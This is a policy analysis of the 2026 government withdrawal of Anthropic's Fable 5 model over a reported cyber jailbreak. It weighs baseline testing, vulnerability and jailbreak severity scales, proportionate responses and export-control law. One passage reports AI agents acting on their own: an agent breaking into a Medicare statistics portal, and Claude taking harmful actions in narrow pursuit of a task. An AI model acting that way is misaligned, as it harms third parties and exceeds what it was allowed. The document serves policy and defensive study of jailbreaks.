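| The report contained known and planted flaws, repairs and test scripts | Moussouris, whom Anthropic chose | Only with Amazon's report |
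| Other models found the same flaws | Anthropic, a party | Partly: the models are available, but the exact material is not |
| Eight other models produced the same exploit demonstration | Anthropic, a party | Partly, for the same reason |
| The new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic, a party | Only with the technique itself |
| The safeguards are "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic, describing CAISI's view | Only if CAISI publishes its tests |
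| The NSA confirmed the bypass | Press reports | No, unless the NSA releases its findings |

An outsider could still run a rough version of the second row by taking open-source code with known flaws and seeing how many public models find them. According to Kahn, signatories of the open letter against the order named GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi as models that could review code in a similar way. They were describing what such models do in daily work, not how they handle Amazon's tasks.

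### Objections to the baseline argument

Anthropic argues that a jailbreak does little harm if people can get the same help elsewhere. This is correct but incomplete. Without this comparison, governments would treat every embarrassing output as an emergency, but it can miss a real danger in several ways.

The first problem is that it usually compares models on single tasks, while attacks consist of many. If an attack has five steps, a weak model that completes each with a probability of 60 percent will complete all five only 8 percent of the time. A model that manages 90 percent on each step will complete the attack 59 percent of the time. A test of any one step could show that both models can do it, even though the second is about seven times as likely to complete the attack. Mythos attracted attention because it could find several flaws and link them into an attack by itself. Kahn notes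 that it was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that UK AISI uses to test hacking ability.

The remedy is to test the whole chain. Staff could apply the reported technique to Fable 5 on a simulated network and compare the result with results from other models. In the Amazon case, Moussouris says that people linked the steps by hand, so the report gives no sign that the technique unlocked this ability, though it doesn't rule that out.

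Small gains can also add up when a model has many users. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If, hypothetically, 200 million people use a model and one in 100,000 of them wants to commit a cyberattack, there are 2,000 potential attackers. If a jailbreak raises each one's chance of success from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 20 to 30. An evaluator who tested a handful of people would almost certainly not detect the difference.

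The objection only works if there is some gain, because 2,000 times zero is zero. Anthropic claims that this technique gave no gain. A comparison that records only "can" or "can't" is poorly suited to showing that, since it would miss a difference of half a percentage point. Many defenders also use the model, and any small gains to them add up in the same way, so the net effect could favor either side.

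A technique demonstrated only narrowly might also work more broadly. Amazon's researchers had the public model for two days before their chief executive raised the finding, and they presumably reported what they had found by then. UK AISI's testers needed only days to extend their own Fable 5 jailbreak from single exchanges to longer agent tasks. But someone who gets only as far as the safety margin has learned little about getting past the rest of the filter. Staff can settle much of this by trying the technique on clearly prohibited requests in a controlled setting and seeing whether the filter holds.

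Finally, the baseline itself may be too dangerous. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a Claude model weaker than Fable to "completely ransomware a machine". If officials compare each new model only with the last one, they can miss a large total increase in the help that models give attackers. If each of ten successive models gives attackers 10 percent more help than the one before, the tenth gives about 2.6 times as much as the original baseline, though no single comparison would look alarming. Staff can guard against this by also comparing each new model with a second baseline whose date stays fixed.

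Administration officials compared whole models, while Anthropic compared the outputs of a particular technique. The officials' comparison explains why a hole in Fable 5's safeguards worried them more than the same hole in GPT-5.5 would have. To show that the hole Amazon reported led to anything dangerous, they also needed an example of the technique drawing out something that only a Mythos-class model could do, and no public account contains one.

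### What limits testing

Staff who want to know how bad a bypass could become need to test the model without its safeguards, which shows the most that a complete bypass could release. Anthropic restricts that version, Mythos 5, to trusted partners. It has promised the US government early access to future models, and its engineers would work alongside the testers. This would help a lot, but staff should run the final comparison themselves because Anthropic has an interest in the result.

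Staff need to test the model both with and without its filters, because either test alone can mislead. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that the public can't reach the unfiltered model, and that Anthropic can change the filtered version at any time. Staff also need to record the date and filter settings with each result. A developer can help by keeping a copy of the model and filter as they were on the day of the report.

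Outsiders had only about three days to reproduce the result on the public product, because the model that returned in July had the new filter. Almost nobody outside Amazon knew what to reproduce. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, quotes the British MP Al Carns complaining that the shutdown had cut off British researchers who were studying the model. Anthropic could still rerun the old version internally, and says that CAISI tested it.

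Secrecy limits checking even when the tests have been good. The transcript has to stay private, but a government can still publish the number of tries, the models it compared, the success rates and the practitioner's conclusion. The United States seemed to be moving toward publishing less. On 26 June Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the National Cyber Director and the White House science adviser about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. His letter is evidence that the reports existed, but it doesn't prove that anyone gave the instruction. If CAISI can't publish, the public has to learn its conclusions from the companies it tests.

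The same problem affects developers' own figures. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that verifiability "remains a challenge" for several of the strongest results Anthropic reported. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bracy that governments need independent testing and not just companies' blog posts.

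Officials mention time as a limit more than any other, but the checks differ greatly in how long they take. Extending a technique to new kinds of attack can take specialists weeks. A first baseline comparison is quick, because it needs only public models and the reported task. Testing five models on ten flaws, with 20 tries per model on each flaw, takes 1,000 runs, which a script can complete in parallel within hours. Anthropic had already checked other models, including GPT-5.5, for the reported ability by the time it published its statement on the night of 12 June. Government staff with Amazon's report could have made a similar check that Friday. If other models had succeeded, ministers would have known that the rest of the testing could probably proceed without an emergency order. If they had all failed, officials would have had much better evidence for the order than a confirmation that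 the bypass worked.

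## Rating how severe the vulnerability is

After staff have tested a reported technique, they have to tell a minister how much it matters, in terms that allow comparison with other reports. Computer security has long had scales for rating flaws in ordinary software, and companies have cited them as a model for rating jailbreaks. These scales are useful, but people often misread the scores, and trained raters disagree about them more than their decimal precision implies.

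### Scores for ordinary software

The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. An analyst answers eight questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a base score from 0 to 10. The first five questions cover how an attacker reaches the faulty software, how difficult the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs, whether a user has to do something such as open a file, and whether the damage spreads to other components. The last three cover how much the attacker can read, change or disable. A score of 7.0 to 8.9 counts as high, and 9.0 or more as critical.

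Log4Shell has the maximum severity score. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record their activity. IBM's *What is the Log4j vulnerability?* explains that attackers could take total control of devices running unpatched versions. According to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2021-44228* (2021), an attacker could do this easily over a network, without an account or any user's help. Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, called the flaw "one of the most serious I've seen in my entire career".

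CVSS scores are based on expert opinion. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers of that version sorted 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups. Experts compared the groups, and the designers used the comparisons to rank them from least to most severe. Experts also helped decide where "high" should end and "critical" begin. The designers then spread the groups in each severity band across that band's scores. A flaw that scores 10 therefore ranks as more severe than one that scores 9, but the difference between the scores doesn't represent a fixed amount of harm.

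A high score doesn't necessarily mean an organisation should act. FIRST stresses that CVSS measures severity and should not be used to measure risk. The base score covers only the properties of a flaw that are the same everywhere, so it leaves out whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether a given organisation runs the software, and what would happen if that software failed. Analysts can account for these factors with two optional scores, but only 55 percent of the CVSS users surveyed for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) used them at work. The paper also cites critics who say the formula has no empirical or theoretical justification and doesn't account for danger to human life, for example from a flaw in a medical device.

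### How much raters disagree

The survey's 196 participants had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average. Each rated four flaws from written descriptions. The researchers chose common types of flaw and focused on three questions that experienced raters had found difficult, so the results show how much raters can disagree, not how much they usually do.

Participants split about 70 to 30 over whether an attacker reached a flaw in Google Chrome through the network or locally. Another flaw let an attacker hide malicious code in a web page, where it ran whenever someone visited. Only 58 percent correctly answered, according to the official guidance, that this attack requires a user to do something. Participants split about 60 to 40 on whether the damage spreads to other components, for all five flaws that the researchers compared. On that question, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 (no better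 than chance) to 1 (full agreement) never rose above 0.08.

Participants' ratings were also inconsistent over time. Nine months later, 59 participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68 percent changed the severity of at least one. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 fell in a different severity band, 27 higher and 24 lower. Because the changes went both ways, raters probably hadn't become stricter or more lenient as a group.

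Raters' experience made no measurable difference. Those who consulted the official documentation while rating did better, but about 30 percent had never read it. The survey tested version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Version 4.0 has since revised the question about user interaction, so raters may now agree more often on that point.

Wunder and colleagues also found that most participants still considered CVSS useful, especially for explaining to customers how serious a flaw is. One wrote, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring."

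### A decision tree instead of a score

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) keeps the questions and drops the number. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it in 2019 with CISA, which then adapted it for American governments and critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. The analyst's answers lead along the branches of a tree to one of four decisions:

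- Track: patch on the usual schedule, and reassess if new information arrives.
- Track*: patch on the usual schedule, but watch the flaw more closely.
- Attend: involve supervisors, and patch sooner than usual.
- Act: involve senior leaders as well, and patch as soon as possible.

Suppose a state's emergency-call system uses a version of Log4j with the Log4Shell flaw. The analyst first rates exploitation as "active", because CISA added Log4Shell to its catalogue of exploited flaws on the day the record became public. The analyst then asks whether attackers can automate the attack, from finding a vulnerable computer to breaking into it, and answers yes. The technical impact is "total", since the attacker gains full control. These three answers come from CISA, and MITRE includes them in the record with a date of February 2025.

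The remaining answers depend on where the software runs. Taking emergency calls is an essential function, and people could die if the system failed, so the combined effect on the agency's mission and the public's well-being is "high" and the path ends at Act. If the same flaw were in a program for booking meeting rooms, the combined effect would be "low" and the path would end at Attend.

The table shows what the tree recommends for any flaw that attackers can automate and that gives them total control.

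| State of exploitation | Low effect on mission and well-being | Medium effect | High effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploitation, no public method | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public proof of concept | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active exploitation | Attend | Act | Act |

A flaw as severe as Log4Shell can therefore score 10 on CVSS and still get a Track decision if nobody has exploited it or published a way to do so, and the affected systems are of medium importance or less. An official who saw only the CVSS score might treat the flaw as an emergency.

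Under CISA's (2022) guide to the decision tree, analysts cannot answer "unknown". They have to choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events, which, as the guide notes, requires reliable historical evidence. Little such evidence exists for AI vulnerabilities, so a version of the tree for jailbreaks would need an "unknown" option. The tree's four outcomes would still suit non-specialist officials well, because each one specifies who should be involved and how fast to move.

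### The scales proposed for jailbreaks

When the Commerce Department issued its order against Fable 5, AI companies had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. CNAS proposed a way to do so on 26 June 2026. On 30 June, Anthropic outlined another that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it published a fuller version in the first days of July.

Anthropic calls its draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0, or informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, or critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes:

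- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools the attacker already has. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth: how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
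- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack. A technique that works on the first or second try scores high.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential gets zero.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve skill. Capability gain depends on whether the output helps expert hackers or only beginners. Ease of weaponization depends on how much skill at prompting AI models an attacker needs to get that output. A jailbreak that produces superb exploit code but takes an expert prompter a week to get working would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

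If a jailbreak gives no capability gain, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique is. Otherwise, raters add the four scores to get a provisional level, which Anthropic allows them to raise but not lower. Its example reasons for raising the level are an output severe enough to require a response on its own, a jailbreak that the developer can't fix soon, and a jailbreak that becomes materially worse when combined with other open findings.

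Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic's examples range from CJS-0, for a database attack of the kind that common tutorials teach, to CJS-4, for a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

Adding the scores can rank a jailbreak with a slight capability gain above one with a severe gain. Suppose every axis ran from 0 to 4 and counted equally. A jailbreak with a slight capability gain (1) that was broad, easy and public (4 each) would total 13. One that gave experts a severe new ability (4) but was narrow, laborious and secret (1, 1 and 0) would total 6. Raters could raise the second jailbreak's level but not lower the first one's. Anthropic could reasonably answer that a small gain for thousands of attackers may do more harm than a large gain for one.

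CNAS also proposes four axes, but it doesn't turn them into a number.

| What the axis covers | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the output is, and whether people could get it anyway | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request the technique works on | Breadth, within cyberattack | Universality, within one domain or across several |
| How much work the model does in one go | No separate axis | Depth: a single exchange, a longer conversation, or an agent working for a long time |
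| How easily other people could get or repeat the technique | Discoverability and ease of weaponization | Diffusion |

CNAS's depth axis measures how much of a task an attacker can hand to an agent, which the CJS scale largely leaves out. An attacker who can hand over a whole task is much more dangerous than one who has to ask for each step. Anthropic's draft accounts for this only indirectly, through breadth, since broader techniques are more likely to cover every step of an attack.

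Neither proposal scores whether attackers are already using the jailbreak, which is the first question in CISA's decision tree. Discoverability and diffusion show who could use a technique, but an official also needs to know who has already used it.

A third scale, the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, comes from the AI security company 0DIN. *Quantifying the Unruly* says 0DIN wanted to give researchers a common language like the one CVSS gave them for software flaws. The framework's criteria include how many kinds of forbidden content a technique can unlock and how accurate and complete the output is, according to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*. 0DIN also defined five standard test cases. Raters who run the same tests should agree more often than raters who judge from a transcript. But an accurate answer can still offer no more than a library book would, so staff would also need to compare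 it with what people can find without the model.

None of the proposals has yet become a common standard for rating jailbreaks that governments have publicly adopted. In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the CJS scale as an early draft and invited criticism.

### Log4Shell, then and now

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, jailbreaking a model to find the flaw would have counted as severe on the CJS scale in December 2021, but would count as CJS-0 today because the capability gain has fallen to zero.

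The only fact that changes is what other tools can do on the day of the rating. A jailbreak rating can therefore become outdated, so both the rating and the baseline comparison behind it need a date.

Log4Shell still scores 10 on CVSS. A hospital that never patched Log4j is in as much danger as it was in 2021, and CISA's answers on the official record still describe active exploitation. If a jailbroken model found Log4Shell in a hospital's systems, an official could therefore be correctly told that the report was both "informational" and "critical". It would be informational for the developer, because the model gave attackers nothing new, and critical for the hospital, which would need to patch its software immediately.

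The choice of baseline also affects how severe the jailbreak looks, even when the rater is honest. A free scanner, a public AI model and a hired criminal are all "existing tools", but not every attacker has all of them. The draft reasonably mentions widely available tools, but raters could still disagree over whether a model that costs hundreds of dollars a month qualifies.

### The Amazon finding, rated twice

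The same exercise shows what the June 2026 dispute was about. The ratings below, given in words rather than points, are inferred from the draft's definitions, and neither Anthropic nor the administration has endorsed them. The account of the researchers' manual steps comes from Katie Moussouris, and the administration's column combines David Sacks's public statements with what unnamed sources told Axios and Fox Business.

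| Axis | On Anthropic's facts | On the administration's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None: weaker public models found the same flaws, and every model tested reproduced the one exploit demonstration | Large: the technique opened abilities of Mythos that threatened national security |
| Breadth | Limited: several flaws, but one kind of request | Wide: the workaround opened the model's full cyber abilities |
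| Ease of weaponization | Moderate: simple prompts, but several manual steps afterwards | High: a stranger could repeat a simple technique |
| Discoverability | None: Amazon reported the technique privately | High, if five other companies had each found it within days |
| Level | CJS-0, informational | CJS-3 or CJS-4, high or critical |

The two sides differ on every row, but capability gain matters far more than the others. If a rater changes only the administration's answer on capability gain to "none", the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Changing only Anthropic's answer to a large gain would raise the rating from the bottom of the scale, probably to somewhere in the middle, and officials could raise it further if the output was severe enough.

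The severity of the vulnerability therefore depends on whether the technique got Fable 5 to produce anything that people could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic's tests suggest that it did not, and no public account contains a counterexample.

The CJS-0 rating is also less certain than it looks, because Anthropic's published results cover only Amazon's tasks. Scoring stops when the capability gain is zero, so a small change in the evidence can move the rating a long way. If the same technique had found one difficult flaw that ordinary models miss, the capability gain would have risen above zero and the other three axes would have counted.

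On the afternoon of 12 June, a careful government rater would have had no baseline comparison unless the NSA had made one. The draft's published rules don't distinguish between finding no gain and not having checked, which are very different. An accurate rating that day would have been a range from informational to critical, with a note that a baseline comparison would narrow it.

The disagreement is easier to see on the CNAS axes. Both sides would have limited universality to one domain, cybersecurity. Moussouris's account suggests a fairly low depth, since people did the linking by hand, and the administration made no public claim about depth. The two sides would have disagreed sharply on unlocks, and perhaps on diffusion. CNAS has no total score, so an official would have had to ask for evidence about the disputed axis.

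### Who writes the scales

Under the CJS scale, a jailbreak that provides no capability gain has no severity, which is what Anthropic argued in June. If the scale had been in force then, and officials had accepted Anthropic's tests, the company would have won the dispute. Anthropic drafted the scale with partners including Amazon, which had reported the jailbreak. Every developer that uses the scale will be rating failures of its own products.

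These interests are a reason to check the rule, but it holds up fairly well. CNAS, which was not a party to the dispute, also puts "already-available capabilities" at the low end of its unlocks axis. The rule's weakness is that it depends on who judges what other tools can do. A developer can choose weak tests or generous comparisons, and outsiders may not see either.

Anthropic's list of reasons for using discretion to raise a level is open-ended, so an official who distrusts a company could raise a rating without new evidence. The written rules also do not make clear whether anyone may raise the rating of a finding whose scoring stopped at zero. Governments could reduce both problems by having their own technical staff rate a jailbreak before seeing the developer's rating, and by requiring anyone who raises a level to record the reason.

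### Whether raters would agree

CVSS users disagreed about how to score vulnerabilities, even though the system has been in use for many years and has official worked examples and an online calculator. The questions on the jailbreak scales are mostly harder. A rater can look up whether an attacker needs an account, but scoring capability gain requires judging what the attacker could have done without the model, which depends on tests, the attacker's skill and the baseline.

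If two raters have an independent 70 percent chance of agreeing on each of four axes, they will agree on all four only about 24 percent of the time (0.7^4 ≈ 0.24). Their totals might still match if the differences cancel out. But a one-level disagreement is large, because each CJS level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

Anthropic, CNAS or a government could measure this cheaply by copying the survey by Wunder and colleagues. Raters from several developers, government offices and universities would score the same ten transcripts separately, then score some of them again months later. The transcripts should include difficult cases, such as the Amazon finding, because raters will easily agree on a public prompt that bypasses all of a model's safeguards. Until someone publishes such a study, an official should ask for two independent ratings and take any difference between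 them into account.

### What the scales leave out

The CJS scale covers only cyberattacks. It has no level for a jailbreak that gets a model to give instructions for making a biological weapon, though Anthropic says a common standard should also help with models that have other powerful capabilities. CNAS's axes cover every domain, but harms from different domains are hard to put on one scale because a stolen database and an epidemic differ in kind as well as in size.

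Both scales rate techniques for getting past safeguards, so they don't apply when an agent causes harm on its own. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal ran without the usual safeguards, and no attacker had tricked it. Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own agents and found two recurring problems, neither of which is a jailbreak. Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

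A scale for incidents would suit these cases better. The US government has one for ordinary cyber incidents. A public version, NCCIC's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, lets users score an incident on categories such as functional impact. NCCIC, the government's former cyber operations centre, recommends that organisations adapt the options to their own needs. But such a tool rates only damage that has already happened, and a minister also needs to know whether the agent could do it again.

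Flaws that look minor separately can be dangerous together. In an example from the CISA guide, one flaw in an ordinary software product lets an attacker run code on it, but only from inside the network. Another lets an attacker view sensitive information in the same product from outside. An attacker can use the second flaw to get into the network and then exploit the first. Analysts who rated each flaw separately would miss this, so the guide tells them to consider such chains.

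The same thing could happen with jailbreaks. One technique might get a model to list flaws, another might get it to write exploit code, and each might be reported to a different developer. Anthropic's draft lets raters raise a level when findings combine, but they can do that only if they know about the other findings. A government desk that received reports about every developer's models would be better placed to notice these combinations than any single company.

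### What to give the minister

A rating helps a minister who has to compare ten reports in a week, and an agreed level helps officials justify a decision not to act. But a rating can also conceal a weak argument, because the score alone doesn't show how the scorer reached it. One participant in Wunder and colleagues' survey said CVSS gave a "veneer of objectivity" to whatever the scorer already believed. Another said they had arbitrarily chosen an answer because it produced the low score they thought was right.

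A single level also hides uncertainty, and the unlikely outcomes it leaves out can matter most. The brief on the invented Model K gave a 75 percent chance that the jailbreak offered attackers nothing new, a 20 percent chance that it had found one new and serious flaw, and a 5 percent chance that it unlocked much more than the company had tried. Suppose staff would rate these cases CJS-0, CJS-2 and CJS-4, and each level from CJS-1 upwards is five times as serious as the one below. If CJS-1 counts as 1 unit of harm, CJS-2 counts as 5 and CJS-4 as 125. The expected harm is then 0.20 × 5 + 0.05 × 125, or 7.25 units, which is between CJS-2 and CJS-3.

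The most likely level is zero, but about 86 percent of the expected harm comes from the least likely case. A minister told only "CJS-0" would probably move on, and one told only "CJS-4" might withdraw the model. The sensible next step is to test whether the technique unlocks more, since that could remove most of the expected harm from the calculation within days, but neither minister would learn this from the rating.

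The minister should therefore get the possible levels with their probabilities, the answer on each axis, and the fact that would change the rating. On 12 June, that could have fitted in two sentences: "The severity is informational if other public models can find the same flaws, and high or critical if they can't. Staff are running the comparison tonight."

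## Choosing, limiting and lifting a response

Once officials have a rating, or at least a range, they have to choose a response. By most accounts, officials in June 2026 gave Anthropic at most two choices, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5. Governments have several milder options, and most are easier to reverse than a shutdown.

### The range of responses

| Response | What it stops | What it costs | How fast it works | How easily officials can undo it |
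|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the developer | Nothing directly, but the developer can search its logs and start on a fix | Staff time | Minutes | There is nothing to undo |
| Ask for a fix by a date | The reported technique, and perhaps close variants | Engineers' time, and more false alarms for users | A day to several weeks | Easily, because the developer can loosen the filter |
| Warn likely targets | Attacks on the flaws that the targets patch | Overtime for the targets; a leaked warning can alert attackers | Hours to send, days or weeks for the patches | Nobody can unsend a warning, but a mistaken one does little harm |
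| Restrict access to verified users | Misuse by anonymous users | Everyone else loses the model | Hours if the developer already has a list, weeks if it doesn't | Easily, by adding names |
| Suspend one feature | Misuse that depends on the feature | Legitimate users lose it too | Hours | Easily |
| Withdraw the model | All misuse of that model | Every customer loses it, including defenders | Hours | The model can return within a day, but some customers may not |

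Officials can combine these responses. If a report includes flaws in hospital software, for example, they should warn the software's maker whatever they decide about the model. They need no legal power to notify, ask or warn, but to restrict access, suspend a feature or withdraw a model, they need either the developer's agreement or a law that lets them require it.

Some fixes take much longer than others. OpenAI repaired the bugs that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, while Anthropic announced its new filter for Fable 5 after 18 days. Restricting access is quick only when the developer knows its customers. Anthropic had vetted the organisations that used Mythos 5, but it had not verified the nationality of Fable 5's users.

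Suspending a feature might have been a suitable response to the Amazon report. Fable 5 already passed blocked cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic could have widened its filter for a few days to cover every request that looked related to security. That would have interrupted a lot of ordinary programming, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. A technique that got past the original filter might also have got past the wider one.

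### Proportionality as a calculation

A response is proportionate if its cost is reasonable for the harm it is likely to prevent. One way to apply this is to add each response's cost to the harm it would not prevent, and choose the response with the lowest total.

Suppose a severe flaw causes losses of 200 a day if nobody acts, where the figures are invented and could be in millions of dollars. Withdrawing the model costs 20 a day and prevents the whole loss. Restricting access to verified users costs 5 a day and prevents 80 percent of the loss, leaving a loss of 40 a day. Officials don't know whether the flaw is severe, so they multiply the remaining loss by *p*, the probability that it is.

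| Response | Expected daily cost | If *p* is 2% | If *p* is 10% | If *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 200*p* | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| Restrict access | 5 + 40*p* | 5.8 | 9 | 25 |
| Withdraw the model | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Doing nothing costs least when *p* is below about 3 percent, the point at which 200*p* = 5 + 40*p*. Restricting access costs least from there to 37.5 percent, where 5 + 40*p* = 20, and withdrawing the model costs least above that.

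An official who considers only the two extremes would withdraw the model whenever *p* exceeded 10 percent, because 200*p* is then more than 20. Adding one intermediate option almost quadruples the probability needed to justify withdrawal, which is a good reason to list the alternatives before arguing about how dangerous the flaw is.

The loss should include only harm that the response would prevent. If attackers could get nine tenths of the same help from other models, withdrawing this one would save at most 20 a day. Withdrawal also costs 20 a day, so it could at best break even. The baseline comparison therefore matters to the choice of response as well as to the rating.

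### What a two-day test changes

Suppose *p* is 30 percent and the developer needs 20 days to fix the flaw. Without further information, restricting access is the best choice and has an expected cost of 340 over the 20 days. If staff can find out in two days whether the flaw is severe, officials can restrict access for those two days, then lift the restriction if the flaw is harmless or withdraw the model for the remaining 18 days if it is severe.

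| Plan | Expected cost over 20 days |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,200 |
| Withdraw the model throughout | 400 |
| Restrict access throughout | 340 |
| Restrict access for two days, then act on a test that is always right | 142 |
| Restrict access for two days, then act on a test that is wrong one time in ten | 237 |

The test cuts the expected cost by more than half if it is always right, and by almost a third if it is sometimes wrong. With the imperfect test, a bad result raises the probability of a severe flaw to 79 percent, which justifies withdrawal. A clean result lowers it to about 4.5 percent, which is slightly too high to justify doing nothing, so officials would keep access restricted and test again.

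At a *p* of 50 percent, officials should withdraw the model immediately, but the test still helps. If the test is always right, withdrawing for two days and then deciding costs 220 on average, compared with 400 for withdrawing throughout. When danger is likely, officials therefore have reason to act tonight and, if a quick test is available, to make the order expire the day after the results are due.

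### Where the calculation fails

The calculation assumes that harm builds up daily and ends when the government acts. But an attacker who has copied patient records keeps them, and nobody can reverse a death. If most of the harm could happen on a single day, two days of testing could be too long to wait, and officials may reasonably withdraw a model at a much lower probability of a severe flaw. If the harm from a severe flaw were 2,000 a day instead of 200, withdrawal would be best at any probability above 3.75 percent.

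Withdrawal has permanent effects too. Customers who move to another supplier may stay there, and an attacker may exploit a flaw that a defender would have used the model to find that week. In this example, restricted access costs at most 45 a day, even when the flaw is certain to be severe, so withdrawal would never be the best response if it cost more than that.

The other problem is that *p* may be a guess. Nobody in the White House could have measured it on 12 June. An official who wants a shutdown can get the formula to recommend one by entering 40 percent where a colleague would enter 35, and the choice will look scientific. Staff can reduce this risk by writing down their estimates before anyone discusses the options, and by telling the minister the range of probabilities over which each response is best. For example, two analysts who put the probability at 5 and 35 percent should both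 recommend restricted access.

### The "is informed" letter

The United States had no law designed for withdrawing a dangerous AI model, so the Commerce Department used export controls. An "is informed" letter is a confidential notice from BIS, the office that runs those controls, telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement starts immediately, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new rule. BIS had previously sent such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein.

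Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic. It required a licence "until further notice", according to Bloomberg's account of the text, carried by News Times in *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

The letter covered people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an American laboratory shows a visiting engineer from India how to make a controlled component, the law treats this as an export to India. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign nationals under this rule.

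A ban on foreign nationals became a shutdown for everyone because Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. A company can block most users in a given country based on where they connect from, but that doesn't reveal their nationality. Anthropic couldn't tell a French student in Boston from her American roommate by their connections. Users can also lie about who they are, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* pointed out before the dispute. It also noted that civil penalties for export violations don't depend on fault, so an honest mistake about a user's nationality could still have led to a fine for Anthropic.

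The rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so Rozenshtein warned that such a control could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### Legal doubts

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

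Lawyers have questioned whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the developer's servers, and the user receives only answers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that the advice was still on the BIS website. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Congress would have had little reason to consider the bill if BIS already had that power.

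Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a comparison with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but excludes object code, the version that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. Distillation, in which a foreign laboratory copies a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, is also laborious reconstruction. The comparison therefore counts against the government if it argues that a model can be copied this way.

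The government has a better argument about what models produce. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, whether a person or a model wrote it. Just Security describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute, working with a specialist in arms export rules, put simple questions to models from four American developers. Every model produced information that those rules probably control, in at least one weapons category. Rozenshtein thinks answers that help with cyberattacks could arguably count as controlled technology in the same way. However, Lutnick's letter restricted two whole models and did not identify any dangerous kind of answer.

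The scope of the order is also hard to defend. The military intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the order covered Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds "without precedent".

Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled, according to The Next Web (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never settle these questions, with little left for the judge to decide. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, still regards the power as available. He told a House committee in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary testing process in the June executive order, according to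 S&P Global.

### Acting first and checking later

The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* and calls it "persuasive". On this view, if officials conclude that a jailbreak could give foreigners a dangerous ability, the cautious step is to stop the export and judge the technical merits afterwards. Export controls generally work this way because nobody can get a technology back once it has left the country. Kessler told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, though BIS has not published that evaluation.

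The argument is strongest when checking takes a few days and the harm could be permanent. It supports a pause while staff test the claim, but it is a poor reason to keep a model offline for weeks, because by then the checking should be finished.

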